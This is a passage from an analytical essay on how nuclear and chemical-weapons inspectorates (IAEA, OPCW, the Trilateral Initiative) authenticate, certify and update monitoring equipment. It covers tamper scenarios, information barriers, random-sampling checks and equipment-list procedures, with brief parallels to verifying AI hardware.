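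Tolk and Zendel report that partners often ask why the IAEA does not trust them. Tolk and Zendel answer that the trust these partners want would in many cases allow the partners to alter the equipment or the data, and that only the Director General could grant that trust, through a directive.

The parties must also agree on when the operator sees the data. Suppose an operator has taken 50 grams of plutonium from a container that held 10 kilograms, and the shared instrument has an error of up to 100 grams. If it reads 9.98 kilograms, the operator can declare 10.00 and stay within the error. If it reads 9.88, declaring 10.00 would fall outside the error, so the operator can declare the true 9.95 and blame a process loss. Doing this with 160 containers would yield 8 kilograms, the amount the IAEA treats as possibly enough for a bomb. The operator should therefore declare the amount before it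 sees the reading.

With older equipment, the inspectorate can split the signal instead of taking over the instrument. Sandia's Enhanced Data Authentication System, or EDAS, is a small box in the cable between the operator's instrument and computer. The original signal runs straight through. The box copies it across an electrical barrier that lets data pass only towards the inspectors, then dates, signs and encrypts the copy. *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context* (Thomas, 2016) recommends placing the box as close to the sensor as possible, since the operator could change the signal anywhere before the split.

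Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, tested EDAS at the Westinghouse fuel factory at Springfields in England. The partners drafted their agreement in 2006, and the trial ran from March to November 2015. The boxes copied data from a barcode scanner and a weighing scale at a portal where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride enter and leave. Thomas, Hymel and colleagues report in *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* that the boxes correctly copied all 698 scans and 663 weighings. Because there were no errors in these 1,361 events, the true error rate is probably below about 0.2%. The operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with the plant.

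The team checked the copies against the operator's own records, so the trial showed that EDAS copies data accurately but did not show that the scale's readings were true. The trial also exposed a serious gap, because the boxes could not detect a disconnected cable. Somebody could have unplugged the scanner, moved a cylinder and plugged the scanner back in, and the record would have shown only a period without activity. The boxes also lacked an enclosure that could protect their keys. The next version detects disconnection, monitors the unused wires in the cable and destroys its key if somebody opens the box. These changes raised the cost of parts for one unit modestly, from roughly $267 to $366.

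To find out whether the instrument itself is honest, inspectors can test it with something they have measured independently, such as a known weight on a scale. For a neutron detector they could bring a sealed source of californium-252, which loses half its strength in about 2.65 years. If the detector counted 1,000 neutrons a second from the source last year, it should now count

$$1{,}000 \times 2^{-1/2.65} \approx 770.$$

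A reading of 1,000 could mean that somebody is replaying last year's measurement. However, the operator sees the inspector arrive with the source and could switch to real data for the day. The test is stronger if inspectors choose its time and place at short notice and compare several instruments. One operator-owned system that the inspectorate also uses has 142 neutron detectors around a plutonium powder process. A source placed near one detector would also raise the counts in nearby detectors, so a forger would have to reproduce the whole pattern.

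*An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) suggests a promising use for shared equipment at plants that will seal spent fuel into canisters for burial. The cranes there already record what they lift and the direction they carry it, and operators are unlikely to regard these data as secret. An inspectorate could compare the crane's record with footage from its own cameras. Nobody will measure the fuel again after burial, so the inspectorate would have to find any mismatch before the operator welds the canister shut.

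A conclusion drawn from shared equipment is independent only if the operator could not have produced the same data while cheating. The IAEA can base a conclusion on a shared instrument if it controls the housing and the keys and has checked the sensor. Otherwise, it may still use the operator's data to look for inconsistencies. Thomas treats EDAS in this way, as a complement to the inspectorate's own instruments.

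### Risks before installation and after disposal

An opponent could compromise a camera before it is installed. During design, an employee or an intruder on the developer's network could change the drawings so that the factory builds in a weakness. During manufacture, a subcontractor could supply a compromised component. Haddal and colleagues recommend contracts that let the buyer audit these companies and require them to keep design files on networks without an internet connection.

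A package in delivery is a better target for an attacker, because its label shows who the customer is. The receiving organisation should compare the software's fingerprint with one obtained from the vendor by another route, such as the telephone. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the download page could replace both the program and the fingerprint beside it. Haddal and colleagues warn against computing fingerprints with the hash function MD5, and with SHA-1 where it can be avoided, because researchers have constructed different files with the same fingerprint.

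Malicious software could stay inactive during the tests in Vienna and start only when the device receives a particular radio signal or is at the coordinates of a particular plant. Inspectors are more likely to find it if they test the device well where it is used, or if they also use a second instrument of a different make. Repairs create the same risk again, so Haddal and colleagues advise the inspectorate to avoid sending units back to the vendor where possible.

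An attacker can study a discarded camera's seals and settings and perhaps learn whether an earlier attack went unnoticed. The inspectorate should therefore erase the camera's data and software and keep the device in its custody until it is destroyed under supervision.

### Signatures over a camera's lifetime

Public-key signatures are secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. *Quantum Attacks Targeting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026) describes how a sufficiently large quantum computer could do this for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the two most common kinds. The paper is about the plants' own systems, but EDAS also uses elliptic-curve signatures.

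If a quantum computer could forge the signatures that cameras use now, new pictures signed that way would no longer be good evidence, but pictures that had reached Vienna before such a computer existed would be, provided that the IAEA had kept its archive safe. Encrypted data are already at risk, because somebody can record them now and decrypt them later. Discarding the temporary keys does not help if the recording contains the public keys, from which a quantum computer could recover the private ones.

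Replacing the signatures is easier for a camera than for a small seal. One of the new standard methods designed to resist quantum computers produces signatures of about 2.4 kilobytes, around forty times the size of EDAS signatures. A signature that long adds little to the size of a picture, but it could be much longer than a message reporting that a seal is intact, and sending it uses battery power. According to its handbook, the IAEA follows the recommendations of standards bodies on cryptography, but it does not appear to have published a timetable for moving its installed devices to the new signatures. The decision will have long-lasting effects. In *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System*, Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi (2016) expected the next generation of cameras to work for at least ten years after installation.

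## Building a device that both inspector and inspected state can trust

The IAEA can insist that only its own staff open its cameras, because a picture of a fuel hall reveals little that a state needs to keep secret. Nuclear warheads are harder to inspect, because the radiation that shows a warhead contains plutonium also reveals how much there is and how it is arranged. The host therefore cannot let foreign inspectors measure that radiation with a device that only they can open and take the readings home. But the inspectors cannot rely on a device that only the host has handled, because the host could replace the plutonium with something else and program the device to approve it.

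The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. They looked for a way to place plutonium and highly enriched uranium from weapons under permanent IAEA monitoring while the material still had a secret shape or composition. The two countries were not free to show the inspectors everything, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire such weapons.

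Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that trying to prove each container held a warhead or component of a particular model would have raised much greater security problems. The parties decided instead to accept secret forms of the material without establishing that these were warheads or parts of warheads. Even a perfect device would therefore have shown only that weapons-grade plutonium had gone into storage, not that anyone had dismantled a warhead.

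### Three questions and a set of lights

The experts first looked for an instrument that could not pick up any secrets, and found none. They then decided to put ordinary, intrusive instruments behind an information barrier. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the planned device, known as the AVNG. It would answer three questions about a closed container:

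1. Does it contain plutonium?
2. Does it contain less than one-tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, as weapons-grade plutonium does?
3. Is the mass of plutonium above an agreed threshold?

A green light meant yes and a red light meant no. If the threshold were 2 kilograms, containers with 2.1 and 4 kilograms would both produce a green light.

Inside, the device has to work with much more information. A germanium detector measures the energies of the gamma rays, from which software calculates the share of each isotope. A second detector counts neutrons that arrive in groups, which come mostly from plutonium-240 atoms splitting on their own. The total mass is then roughly

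$$m_{\mathrm{Pu}} \approx \frac{m_{240}}{f_{240}},$$

where $m_{240}$ is the mass of plutonium-240 and $f_{240}$ is its share of the plutonium. If the neutrons indicate 150 grams of plutonium-240 and the gamma rays a share of 6%, the container holds about 2.5 kilograms. The device has to keep these secret numbers until it has compared the result with the threshold.

The barrier restricts where the measurement data can go. The computers have no hard drives and hold secret data only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. The program is stored on a chip that nobody can rewrite. Operators have only a few simple switches, metal enclosures block radio signals, and the line to the display carries data in only one direction. If somebody breaks into the system during a secret measurement, a "security watchdog" cuts the power. PNNL, an American national laboratory, explains that the inspectors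 never see the data but may know everything about how the device processes it.

The AVNG also has an open mode, in which inspectors can see the full readings from unclassified samples. The switches that select the mode have no data connection to the measuring equipment, so the equipment receives no signal about whether a sample is classified. This makes it harder to build a device that works correctly only during tests, but a program written to cheat could still recognise a familiar test source from its radiation.

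### Demonstrated but never used

American experts demonstrated a first version at Los Alamos in June 1999. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) reports that it had undergone neither host certification nor authentication. In August 2000 they showed a Russian delegation a second system, which checked six attributes in about an hour, including the plutonium's age and whether the object was symmetrical. They used it on unclassified samples and on a real component of an American weapon. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* reports that the Russians chose the plutonium oxide sample for a repeat measurement, saw the watchdog shut the system down, and then examined the equipment up close. The American side had certified the system for its own facility and documented it as if Russia would authenticate it, but the four-day visit did not amount to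 authentication.

The barrier made the prototypes hard to repair. Some faults occurred only in secure mode, when the experts could not see any diagnostic information, and they spent a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes. That would help with repairs, but the host would then know more than the inspectors about why a measurement had failed.

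The project ended in 2002, after new administrations in Washington and Moscow lost interest. The final report of the joint working group found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. That seems too optimistic, since Mayhew's *Verification Is Possible* (2021) lists equipment authentication among the matters still open at the end, along with the cost and the conditions under which the removal of material would count as irreversible. In late 2001 the experts had not set the mass threshold either. The two states were supposed to negotiate agreements with the IAEA next, but VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* notes that those negotiations never took place.

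American and Russian scientists continued without the IAEA. A Russian laboratory built the AVNG to a joint design and demonstrated it at Sarov in June 2009. It had host certification for the Russian facility and many features to help with authentication, but the IAEA, as the intended inspector, would still have had to authenticate it.

### Who has the device last

If the inspectorate builds the device and the host takes it away for a week to certify it, the host could add a few lines of code that turn the light green for a container of lead. The inspectorate would therefore want the device back for another check, but afterwards the host could not be sure that nobody had added a transmitter. Changing the order does not help, because whoever was last alone with the device could have altered it.

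Buying the device from a neutral company does not ensure that both sides can trust it. Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* defines the provider of a device as the last party to have sole control of it, so a commercial detector that has been in the host's storeroom counts as provided by the host.

New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, left this problem largely unsolved. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains that inspectors who provided their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could partly dismantle the equipment during an eight-hour examination with an inspector present, and it stored the equipment between uses. The inspectors mainly checked that the detectors responded to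 a test source. This was tolerable because the detectors only counted neutrons, mostly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. A host would have a much stronger reason to tamper with a device that approves warheads.

In the Trilateral Initiative, the United States and Russia would have examined any IAEA equipment by methods they did not disclose. They might have rejected a device without giving a reason or even returning it. The working group therefore agreed that all three parties should design, make, test and authenticate the equipment together, and keep doing so for as long as they used it.

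### Copies, random choice and joint custody

Joint work alone does not stop somebody from changing a unit later. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a sequence that gives neither side the last look at the unit in use:

1. Both sides develop the design together.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
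3. The inspectors choose one copy at random for the measurement and at least one other to take home.
4. They examine the copy at home however they like, and both sides seal the remaining copies as spares.
5. Both sides test the chosen unit together.
6. They use it for the measurement.

The host can accept any choice of copies because it has already certified them all. The inspectors can destroy the copy they take home without touching the one in use. The host does not know in advance which copy will leave the country, so altering any of them is risky.

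This works only if the copies stay identical after the choice. If the host has access to the chosen unit overnight, it could alter the unit, and examining the twin in another country would not reveal the change. Joint seals are supposed to prevent this, but Vavrek and colleagues assume that a state with enough resources can defeat most seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace. The chosen unit should therefore go straight from the draw to the measurement, with both sides watching. MacArthur and colleagues concede that the process can be cumbersome and expensive.

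They also rule out secret keys and any "black boxes" that one side supplies. The IAEA's cameras depend on a key that the host cannot read. If a device that handles warhead data used such a key, the host could not tell what else the device was sending out under the key's protection.

Test objects with known properties help both sides check the device. The AVNG has to measure a californium source each time it starts, and inspectors can check whether its lights are correct for known plutonium samples. The best test object would be a warhead component, but inspectors may not measure one openly, so they have to use unclassified samples that may be quite unlike the real items. Langner and colleagues discuss an electronic simulator that imitates the pulses from a detector, so that inspectors would not depend on samples that the host controls.

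Vavrek and colleagues made such tests harder to anticipate. In one attack they considered, the host removes a tenth of the radioactive material from a weapon and installs code that duplicates a tenth of the gamma-ray signals only during the inspection, so a test with a known source the day before would find nothing wrong. Their method runs the system through a secret random series of settings, which can include the clock, before the host receives it and again after the host returns it. In the laboratory, comparing the two sets of outputs revealed two kinds of tampering. The method would probably miss an attack triggered by something outside those settings, such as a radio signal, and it fails if the host can undo its changes before returning the system.

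### What a random sample can find

Suppose the parties make 100 units, and the host secretly alters 10 of them during certification. The inspectors draw 20 at random and take them apart, and their examination always detects an alteration. Of the $\binom{100}{20}$ possible draws, $\binom{90}{20}$ contain only unaltered units. The chance of finding at least one altered unit is therefore

$$1 - \frac{\binom{90}{20}}{\binom{100}{20}} \approx 1 - 0.095 \approx 90\%.$$

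The host's real chance of success is much lower than the remaining 10%, because the inspectors also have to pick an altered unit for the measurement. If they choose one of the other 80 at random, the chance that the host escapes detection and gets an altered unit into use is

$$0.095 \times \frac{10}{80} \approx 1.2\%.$$

The host would do best to alter four units, which raises this to about 2%, but it would then have a 60% chance of being caught.

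These numbers depend on how reliably the inspectors recognise an alteration when they examine a unit. If they recognise it in only half of the altered units they open, the chance of finding at least one falls from 90% to 66%. If they recognise it in one in ten, the chance falls to 18%. Detection rates are hard to know in advance. Brotz suggests measuring them by planting changes in a design and counting how many the examiners miss.

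A flaw that all 100 units share is worse, because if the back door is in the agreed drawings, or in a chip the factory puts into every unit, the inspectors can open all 100 and find that each matches the design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the same point about scanning AI chips. A random sample reveals differences between units, so the inspectors have to check the design separately.

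Sampling can also protect the host. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, suggest that the inspectors supply $n$ copies, the host takes apart all but two, and the parties use those two interchangeably. They put the chance of an undetected substitution at

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)},$$

or 2.2% for ten copies. This is the chance that two particular copies survive, so it fits an attack that needs both of them. If a single copy with a hidden transmitter is enough, its chance of surviving is $2/n$, or 20%.

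Few governments would pay for 100 complete devices with germanium detectors and destroy 20 of them. The method is more practical for circuit boards, which is a good reason to build the device from separate modules.

### Does it only work for simple devices?

These remedies may work only for devices that do very little, and the history supports this objection. An American system built between 2005 and 2008 used commercial parts and Windows XP wherever possible. White reports that this made it easier to build but harder to authenticate. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, conclude that after thirty years of research nobody had demonstrated a system that satisfied both the host and the inspectors.

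Later projects mostly tried to make the electronics simpler:

| Device | Electronics | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| American demonstration, 2000 | Several Intel computers running MS-DOS | Answered six questions about plutonium |
| American system, 2005–2008 | Windows XP computer, with an 8-bit chip as the barrier | Answered three questions about plutonium |
| UK-Norway device, tested in 2012 | One 8-bit chip | Checked whether plutonium was weapons-grade |
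| Kütt and Glaser, 2019 | A 1970s processor with 4,237 transistors | Told two radioactive sources apart |
| Kowitt and colleagues, 2026 | About 500 analogue parts and no software | Told enriched from depleted uranium |

The UK-Norway project was the first in which a state with nuclear weapons and one without developed such a device together. In 2009 they built one prototype of an early version in each country, both from the same agreed design, according to the UK Government (2012). A later version measured plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the partners wrote two versions of its software, one in a high-level programming language and one much closer to machine code, to find out which was easier to authenticate. They still called the device a research tool that would be challenging to use in the field.

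Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe computer in their warhead detector because nobody in the 1970s is likely to have hidden a back door in its processor to defeat a device that did not exist yet. The detector took two to three minutes per measurement and clearly separated 150 measurements of a valid source from 150 of an invalid one. But inspectors would still have to establish that a particular chip is the old design.

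Kowitt and colleagues removed the processor. Their apparatus sends pulses of neutrons through an object to a detector two metres away. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons of particular energies, and a neutron's energy determines when it arrives, so fewer neutrons reach the detector at particular times. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive in two time windows, one where uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one where it does not. The ratio of the two count rates was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam prevents inspectors from working out the object's composition from the ratio.

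A host could cheat more subtly by replacing only a tenth of the enriched uranium. If the ratio changed in proportion, the difference would be only 0.011, and detecting it at three standard deviations would take roughly 24 times as many counts.

The usual reply to the objection is that the part of a complex device that must be trusted can be small. Kowitt and colleagues disconnect the oscilloscope after using it to set the time windows, and raw detector signals reach only 15 components on the board. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a similar division for AI hardware, with a small separate processor that is easier to audit than the whole accelerator.

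This reply works better for the host than for the inspectors. In the Windows XP system, the simple chip between the computer and the display could limit what information got out, whatever the computer did. But if somebody had altered the computer to report more plutonium than was there, the chip would have turned on the green light anyway. Dividing a device helps the inspectors only if the trusted part can check what it receives from the complex part.

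Where the parties must also trust the complex part, Brotz proposes checking it at every stage of development. The parties compare the circuit diagram with the agreed requirements, then the layout with the diagram, and finally the finished board with the layout. At each stage they check that it has the agreed functions and no others. This is the most promising approach for programmable devices, but Brotz acknowledges that many of the tools for these comparisons do not exist yet and that a match would still leave some doubt.

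The simple design also has drawbacks. To measure at different times, the parties have to adjust or rebuild the analogue circuit by hand, whereas they could reprogram a digital one. Only the circuit board is simple, and Kowitt and colleagues leave open how to authenticate the detector, the high-voltage supply, the cables and the connection to the neutron generator, any of which a host could alter to change the count.

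## Keeping approved equipment up to date

Manufacturers replace their products every few years, but changing an approved description requires a procedure. The OPCW soon ran into this problem. The Conference adopted the first equipment list in May 1997, and by October 1998 a secretariat task force had found enough gaps to propose 19 new kinds of item.

The OPCW's 1998 proposals noted that inspectors had no approved wet-weather clothing, sun hat or duct tape. Inspectors needed the tape to seal the gap between their gloves and protective suits, where a chemical agent could get in. The proposals also included a miner's lamp, which would leave both hands free, and a compressor, which would let inspectors fill air cylinders on site instead of shipping full ones as dangerous goods.

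The duct tape, sun hat, lamp and compressor went to the Executive Council in April 1999 but were not added to the list until 30 November 2010, more than twelve years after the first proposal. The OPCW's 2010 list notes that nobody had approved them in the meantime, but gives no reason. The Director-General had sent the 1998 proposals to the Conference as a single package that included surveillance equipment, so an objection to that equipment may have delayed the other items. Until October 2002, the members also had no agreed procedure for adding a new kind of item.

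But that explains only the first four years of the delay. The secretariat put the temperature logger through the new procedure in 2003 and 2004, and could have included the duct tape. There is no sign that it tried again with the tape before the general revision of 2010, so the members are probably not to blame for the whole delay.

Two of the 19 items reached the inspectors by a shorter route, as additions to equipment already on the list. In March 2010 the secretariat announced an acoustic coupler, which connects equipment to a telephone line through the handset, as a component of the fax machine and the secure telephone. It first announced the compressor under line 17, which in the 2010 list is the breathing apparatus whose cylinders the compressor fills. The secretariat announced it before the Conference had approved compressors, since the last equipment notice of 2010 went out on 23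 September, according to the OPCW's consolidated list of 2020. This was a sensible way to get useful tools to inspectors, but the same step can bring in a device that the members would have wanted to discuss.

### The cameras that never reached the list

The 1998 package also contained four kinds of monitoring equipment, mainly for plants that destroy chemical weapons. The secretariat wanted them because they would reduce the cost of verification.

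- A closed-circuit television system would record for a month or longer. It had to be completely separate from the host's own cameras, and it would have no link to The Hague.
- Tracking devices would report the position of treaty-related items to within 25 metres, by satellite if necessary. They could also detect movement, an opened door or an attempt to tamper with them.
- A flow monitor on the outside of a pipe would record when the flow started and stopped.
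- A photographic system would build a three-dimensional model of a plant and point out any changes between two inspections.

This equipment would have made the OPCW work more like the IAEA, which leaves devices on site to keep recording after its inspectors go. A host would have had to consider much more than what the inspectors carried in and out.

None of the four is on the 2010 list, and the column giving the reason for each change does not mention them. The OPCW does not appear to have published an explanation. The members may have refused the equipment, or the secretariat may have dropped the idea. It is also unclear whether the monitoring equipment was still in the package that went to the Council in April 1999.

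Facility agreements, which set out how the OPCW inspects a particular plant, might offer another route. Part III of the Convention's Verification Annex lets the secretariat install continuous monitoring instruments in conformity with the Convention and these agreements. It also lets inspectors use the host's own instruments to monitor the destruction of weapons. This could explain why the secretariat managed without its own cameras, since a plant that destroys nerve agent already has plenty of cameras and sensors. But inspectors who rely on these have the same problem the IAEA has with operator-controlled instruments.

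A facility agreement probably does not replace the Conference's approval either. It can settle where a camera goes, but the camera probably still has to be of an approved kind. If an agreement were enough, the secretariat would not have needed to ask in 1998 for monitoring equipment to be put on the list. The 2010 list mentions facility agreements only as a place to write down restrictions on equipment.

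### The revision of 2010

In April 2008 the Second Review Conference, a special session where members reviewed how the Convention was working, asked the secretariat to review all the requirements and specifications from 1997. The conference considered it essential that the OPCW be able to adjust the list "promptly as items become obsolete". The secretariat consulted the Scientific Advisory Board, a group of outside experts, at two of its sessions and sent a proposed new list to the Council on 29 March 2010. Some states suggested amendments, which the secretariat included in a corrected version in September. The Council recommended the list on 6 October, and the Conference adopted it on 30 November.

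The revision took 956 days from request to adoption. The secretariat and its advisers spent 710 of those days, about three-quarters, producing a proposal. The states' comments, the Council's recommendation and the Conference's decision took the other 246. In this case, preparing the proposal delayed approval more than the vote did.

The Conference approved the hand-held satellite telephone along with the four items from 1999, and the camcorder entry now covers digital recording. But the list kept entries for the 35-millimetre film camera and the portable fax machine. The OPCW's consolidated list of November 2025 shows that the secretariat had stopped using its only listed 35-millimetre camera by October 2025. It had also stopped using the only devices under the entries for weighing equipment and for the data scope, a small telescope that gives bearing and range. It owned no device for acoustic-resonance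 spectroscopy, a way to examine a closed munition by making it vibrate. An entry with no device in use does little harm, but it still allows the secretariat to buy something new under it with 30 days' notice.

The Conference does not appear to have changed the list since 2010. The OPCW's notice of April 2026 still relies on the 2010 decision and cites no later amendment. The specifications have not changed either. For general, administrative and analytical equipment, the 2025 consolidated list cites no revision later than a Council decision of July 2009. Yet the equipment kept changing, and the secretariat issued 42 equipment notices between the adoption of the 2010 list and August 2025, or nearly three a year.

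As a result, the laptops in use still have screens smaller than the 15-inch minimum, as the Dell E6410 did. The 2025 consolidated list names 13 notebook models under the computer entry, of which three were still in use: two rugged Dells and the Lenovo ThinkPad X1 Yoga, all with 14-inch screens. The secretariat had retired the ThinkPad T15 and T590, whose 15.6-inch screens meet the minimum. The specification also requires a VGA port (an analogue display connector), which the X1 Yoga lacks.

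A host could use the mismatch in screen size as a pretext to exclude the laptop, even though a difference of an inch doesn't put secrets at risk and the smaller laptop is easier to carry. The secretariat could correct the entry through the OPCW's 2003 procedure. It may not have done so because nobody has objected, and because a proposal to correct the screen size would let members reopen the rest of the entry.

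### What a new notice tells the host

In August 2025 the OPCW secretariat announced the X1 Yoga laptop a second time because its appearance had changed slightly, and a decontamination lotion again because it came from a new supplier. The same notice introduced a long-sleeved shirt and two kinds of bag. In August 2021 the secretariat had repeated its notices for at least nine seals, power strips and adapters only because they had moved to a different category or line of the list of approved equipment.

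A change of appearance can matter, because an official at the airport who has a photograph of the old laptop may suspect tampering when the casing looks different. These notices take the secretariat little effort, but they require attention from the reader. The August 2025 notice covered eight products, and a busy official has to find the laptop and the digital camera among the shirts and bags.

The notices are less informative about the changes that matter most for a computer. They have columns for the model, the supplier and any approved change of specification, but none for the software version. The 2025 notice also describes the laptop as the X1 Yoga "series", a name Lenovo has used for several generations with different processors and wireless chips. A state can therefore learn from the notice that the outside of the laptop has changed, but not which chips are inside or which version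 of Windows it runs.

The secretariat has sometimes given more detail than it did in the notice for the laptop. In June 2007 it told members that it had upgraded an older chemical analyser to match the capabilities of a newer model. Two years later it reported a new connection for the analyser's helium supply. A host's engineer could use such descriptions to decide whether to look at the instrument again, but the rules do not require this much detail.

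### New functions under old entries

A device can also do something quite different from its predecessors and still arrive under an old entry. The consolidated list of 2025 and the notice of April 2026 contain several examples:

| Entry on the 2010 list | Device | Usable from | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night-vision scope | Thermal camera | March 2014 | Shows differences in temperature |
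| Portable camcorder | iPad mini, since retired | March 2014 | A general-purpose computer with wireless connections |
| Instant camera | LiveU LU200 | May 2018 | Sends live video over mobile networks |
| Hand-held satellite telephone | Vismo messenger and tracker | September 2018 | Reports its own position |
| Global Positioning System (GPS) | Apple AirTag | May 2026 | Broadcasts a signal that nearby Apple devices pick up |

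The thermal camera illustrates what can get lost. The approved scope has to work by starlight or other surrounding light, so it shows roughly what an inspector could have seen by day. A thermal camera can show which pipes are hot and sometimes how full a tank is. A chemical company might reasonably accept the scope but object to the thermal camera. Similarly, the instant camera's entry protects the host by requiring that the pictures stay on a removable medium, but that does little if another device under the same entry can send live video out of the plant.

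The members approved the entries before these devices existed, and the secretariat alone decided that the entries covered them. This doesn't mean that the inspectors misused anything. They may need live video for work in a war zone, and a host can still restrict a device at a particular plant.

The AirTag is the clearest case. It conflicts with the ban on emitting signals. A later specification could have resolved this, but the notice has "N/A" where it would cite an approved change. The ban is also an operational requirement, and the procedure for revising specifications does not cover those. The AirTag also fails other parts of the entry. A GPS device must be able to display its position in degrees, minutes and seconds, accurate to one second, which is about 31 metres from north to south. The AirTag has no display and no GPS receiver. The specification also requires an accurate reading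 at any location for at least 18 hours a day, but the AirTag relies on passing Apple devices to report its position, so it would report nothing at a remote site where nobody carries one.

Going by what the OPCW has published, the AirTag does not conform to its entry. The most likely explanation is harmless. Inspectors probably want to find lost luggage, and they could leave the tag at the airport or take its battery out before entering a plant. If so, one sentence in the notice explaining this would have reassured most hosts. The secretariat had also put earlier trackers under a different entry. In April 2025 the OPCW announced two satellite tracking devices under the entry for the hand-held satellite telephone, which has to transmit. Neither entry was written for trackers, and the Conference never approved the tracking equipment that the secretariat proposed in 1998. That equipment was for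 following treaty-related items, not luggage or inspectors, but the members have still not discussed trackers of any kind.

The devices under the GPS entry had stopped meeting its requirements long before the AirTag. The entry forbids any interface with other equipment, yet the Garmin GPSMAP 60Cx, which inspectors could use from January 2009, has a USB port. The Garmin Montana 650, which followed in 2014, has a built-in camera and can exchange data with other Garmin devices by radio. A hand-held receiver that fully meets the entry would be hard to find today. When a requirement becomes this impractical, people get used to ignoring it, and it no longer protects the host from devices it should exclude.

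Both faults arise because the procedure depends on whether a product is new and which line it belongs to, not on whether it can sense, store or transmit anything that the old one could not. A tracker and a laptop with a new lid both count as new products, so once the secretariat has found a line for the tracker, the states hear about both in the same way and with the same 30 days.

### How the IAEA replaces its devices

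The IAEA's secretariat authorises new types of equipment itself, so the agency has no list of this kind that could go out of date. The devices are a harder problem, because they stay in nuclear plants for years and the agency has to keep them working there.

The IAEA's current surveillance camera took more than five years to develop and was expected to take another four to five to install, so the electronic parts chosen at the start would be about ten years old when the last camera went up. If the next generation takes as long and then works for ten years, as the agency's specialists expected, the IAEA could need a supply of some chips for twenty years, much longer than most stay on the market.

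When a manufacturer discontinues a chip, the agency can use a stock of old chips bought in advance or redesign the circuit board. Using the old chips keeps a design that experts have already tried to attack, but any weakness they find later stays in the device. A redesign can remove the weakness, but the new chip may have a debugging port or a radio that the old one lacked, and somebody has to examine the device again.

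Old and new devices also have to work side by side for years. The agency needs spare parts and trained technicians for both, and it has to keep both sets of cryptographic keys safe. The IAEA is also replacing its metal seals, which for decades inspectors had to send back to Vienna to be checked. It has been introducing a seal that inspectors can check on the spot.

Software changes more often than hardware, and the IAEA can update some installed devices remotely. The agency does not appear to have published a rule on which changes need a new authorisation. Taken literally, the Sandia specialists' advice to reassess a device after any modification would apply even to correcting a spelling mistake in a menu. It would also delay urgent security fixes, which would be a bigger problem for AI monitoring software.

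The sealed core of the IAEA's current camera suggests a more practical way to decide which changes need a new assessment. Parts outside the core do not affect the authenticity of the pictures, so a new bracket or power supply should need only an ordinary test. A change to the sensor, the signing software or the keys affects what a signature proves, so it should need a new assessment even if the equipment still does the same job. Sandia's electronic seal, for example, did the same job through four generations, but each time its engineers changed who could forge a message from it, and a reviewer who looked only at the seal's function would have missed this most important change.

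This line protects the inspectorate better than the host. A power supply outside the core could contain a microphone without making the pictures any less authentic, so a host has reason to care about parts that the IAEA can treat as routine. The host's protection depends on the agreement for its own plant. If the agreement specifies the camera model, the IAEA has to go back to the state before installing a different one. If it only provides for "a surveillance camera" in a certain hall, the state may have consented in advance to every later model. The OPCW's broad entries create the same difficulty, but in the IAEA's case one state faces it alone.

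### What slow approval protects

It would be easy to conclude that both organisations should simply approve equipment faster. But a host gains something from old equipment. An official who has checked the same model at the airport for ten years will notice an extra screw. Engineers from many countries have had the chance to examine it, and a problem that one of them finds can help the others. (An attacker has had the same ten years to practise.)

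Changing equipment slowly also helps inspectorates treat states equally. If inspectors bring a more sensitive analyser to one country in March than to its neighbour in January, the first country may ask why. A stable list makes such differences less common, but they never disappear, because the OPCW's rules keep old equipment in use until it wears out. Frequent changes would also favour states with large laboratories. A government with two specialists cannot examine a new camera, a new telephone and a new laptop every few months, and would have to trust the secretariat or a richer ally.

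Above all, delay can keep out functions that the inspection doesn't need. Makers of consumer electronics add radios, cameras and links to online services because most buyers like them, but an inspected state usually does not. The purpose of a 2010 requirement that forbids a GPS receiver to transmit is still sound, though the requirement may look old-fashioned.

This argument works only if the old requirement constrains the new device, and the OPCW's experience suggests that it often does not. Inspectors need equipment that shops still sell. Four ThinkPad models that the secretariat announced in April 2023 were out of use by October 2025, at most 869 days after inspectors could first take them on a mission. The temperature logger's approval took 417 days, almost half as long. When formal approval is that slow, the secretariat has good reason to use an existing entry that roughly fits the new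 device. Members are then left with an outdated list that no longer protects them.

A better rule would make how soon inspectors can use a new model depend on what has changed. Each notice could list what the model can sense, store or transmit that its predecessor could not, and which software it runs. If it can do nothing new, inspectors could start using it at once. If it can do more, the Council could decide whether it still fits the existing entry or has to go to the Conference as a new kind of item. Under this rule, the laptop with the new lid would have needed only an updated photograph, and the secretariat would have had to explain to the Council how inspectors would use an AirTag.

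## Which AI verification tools would need certification

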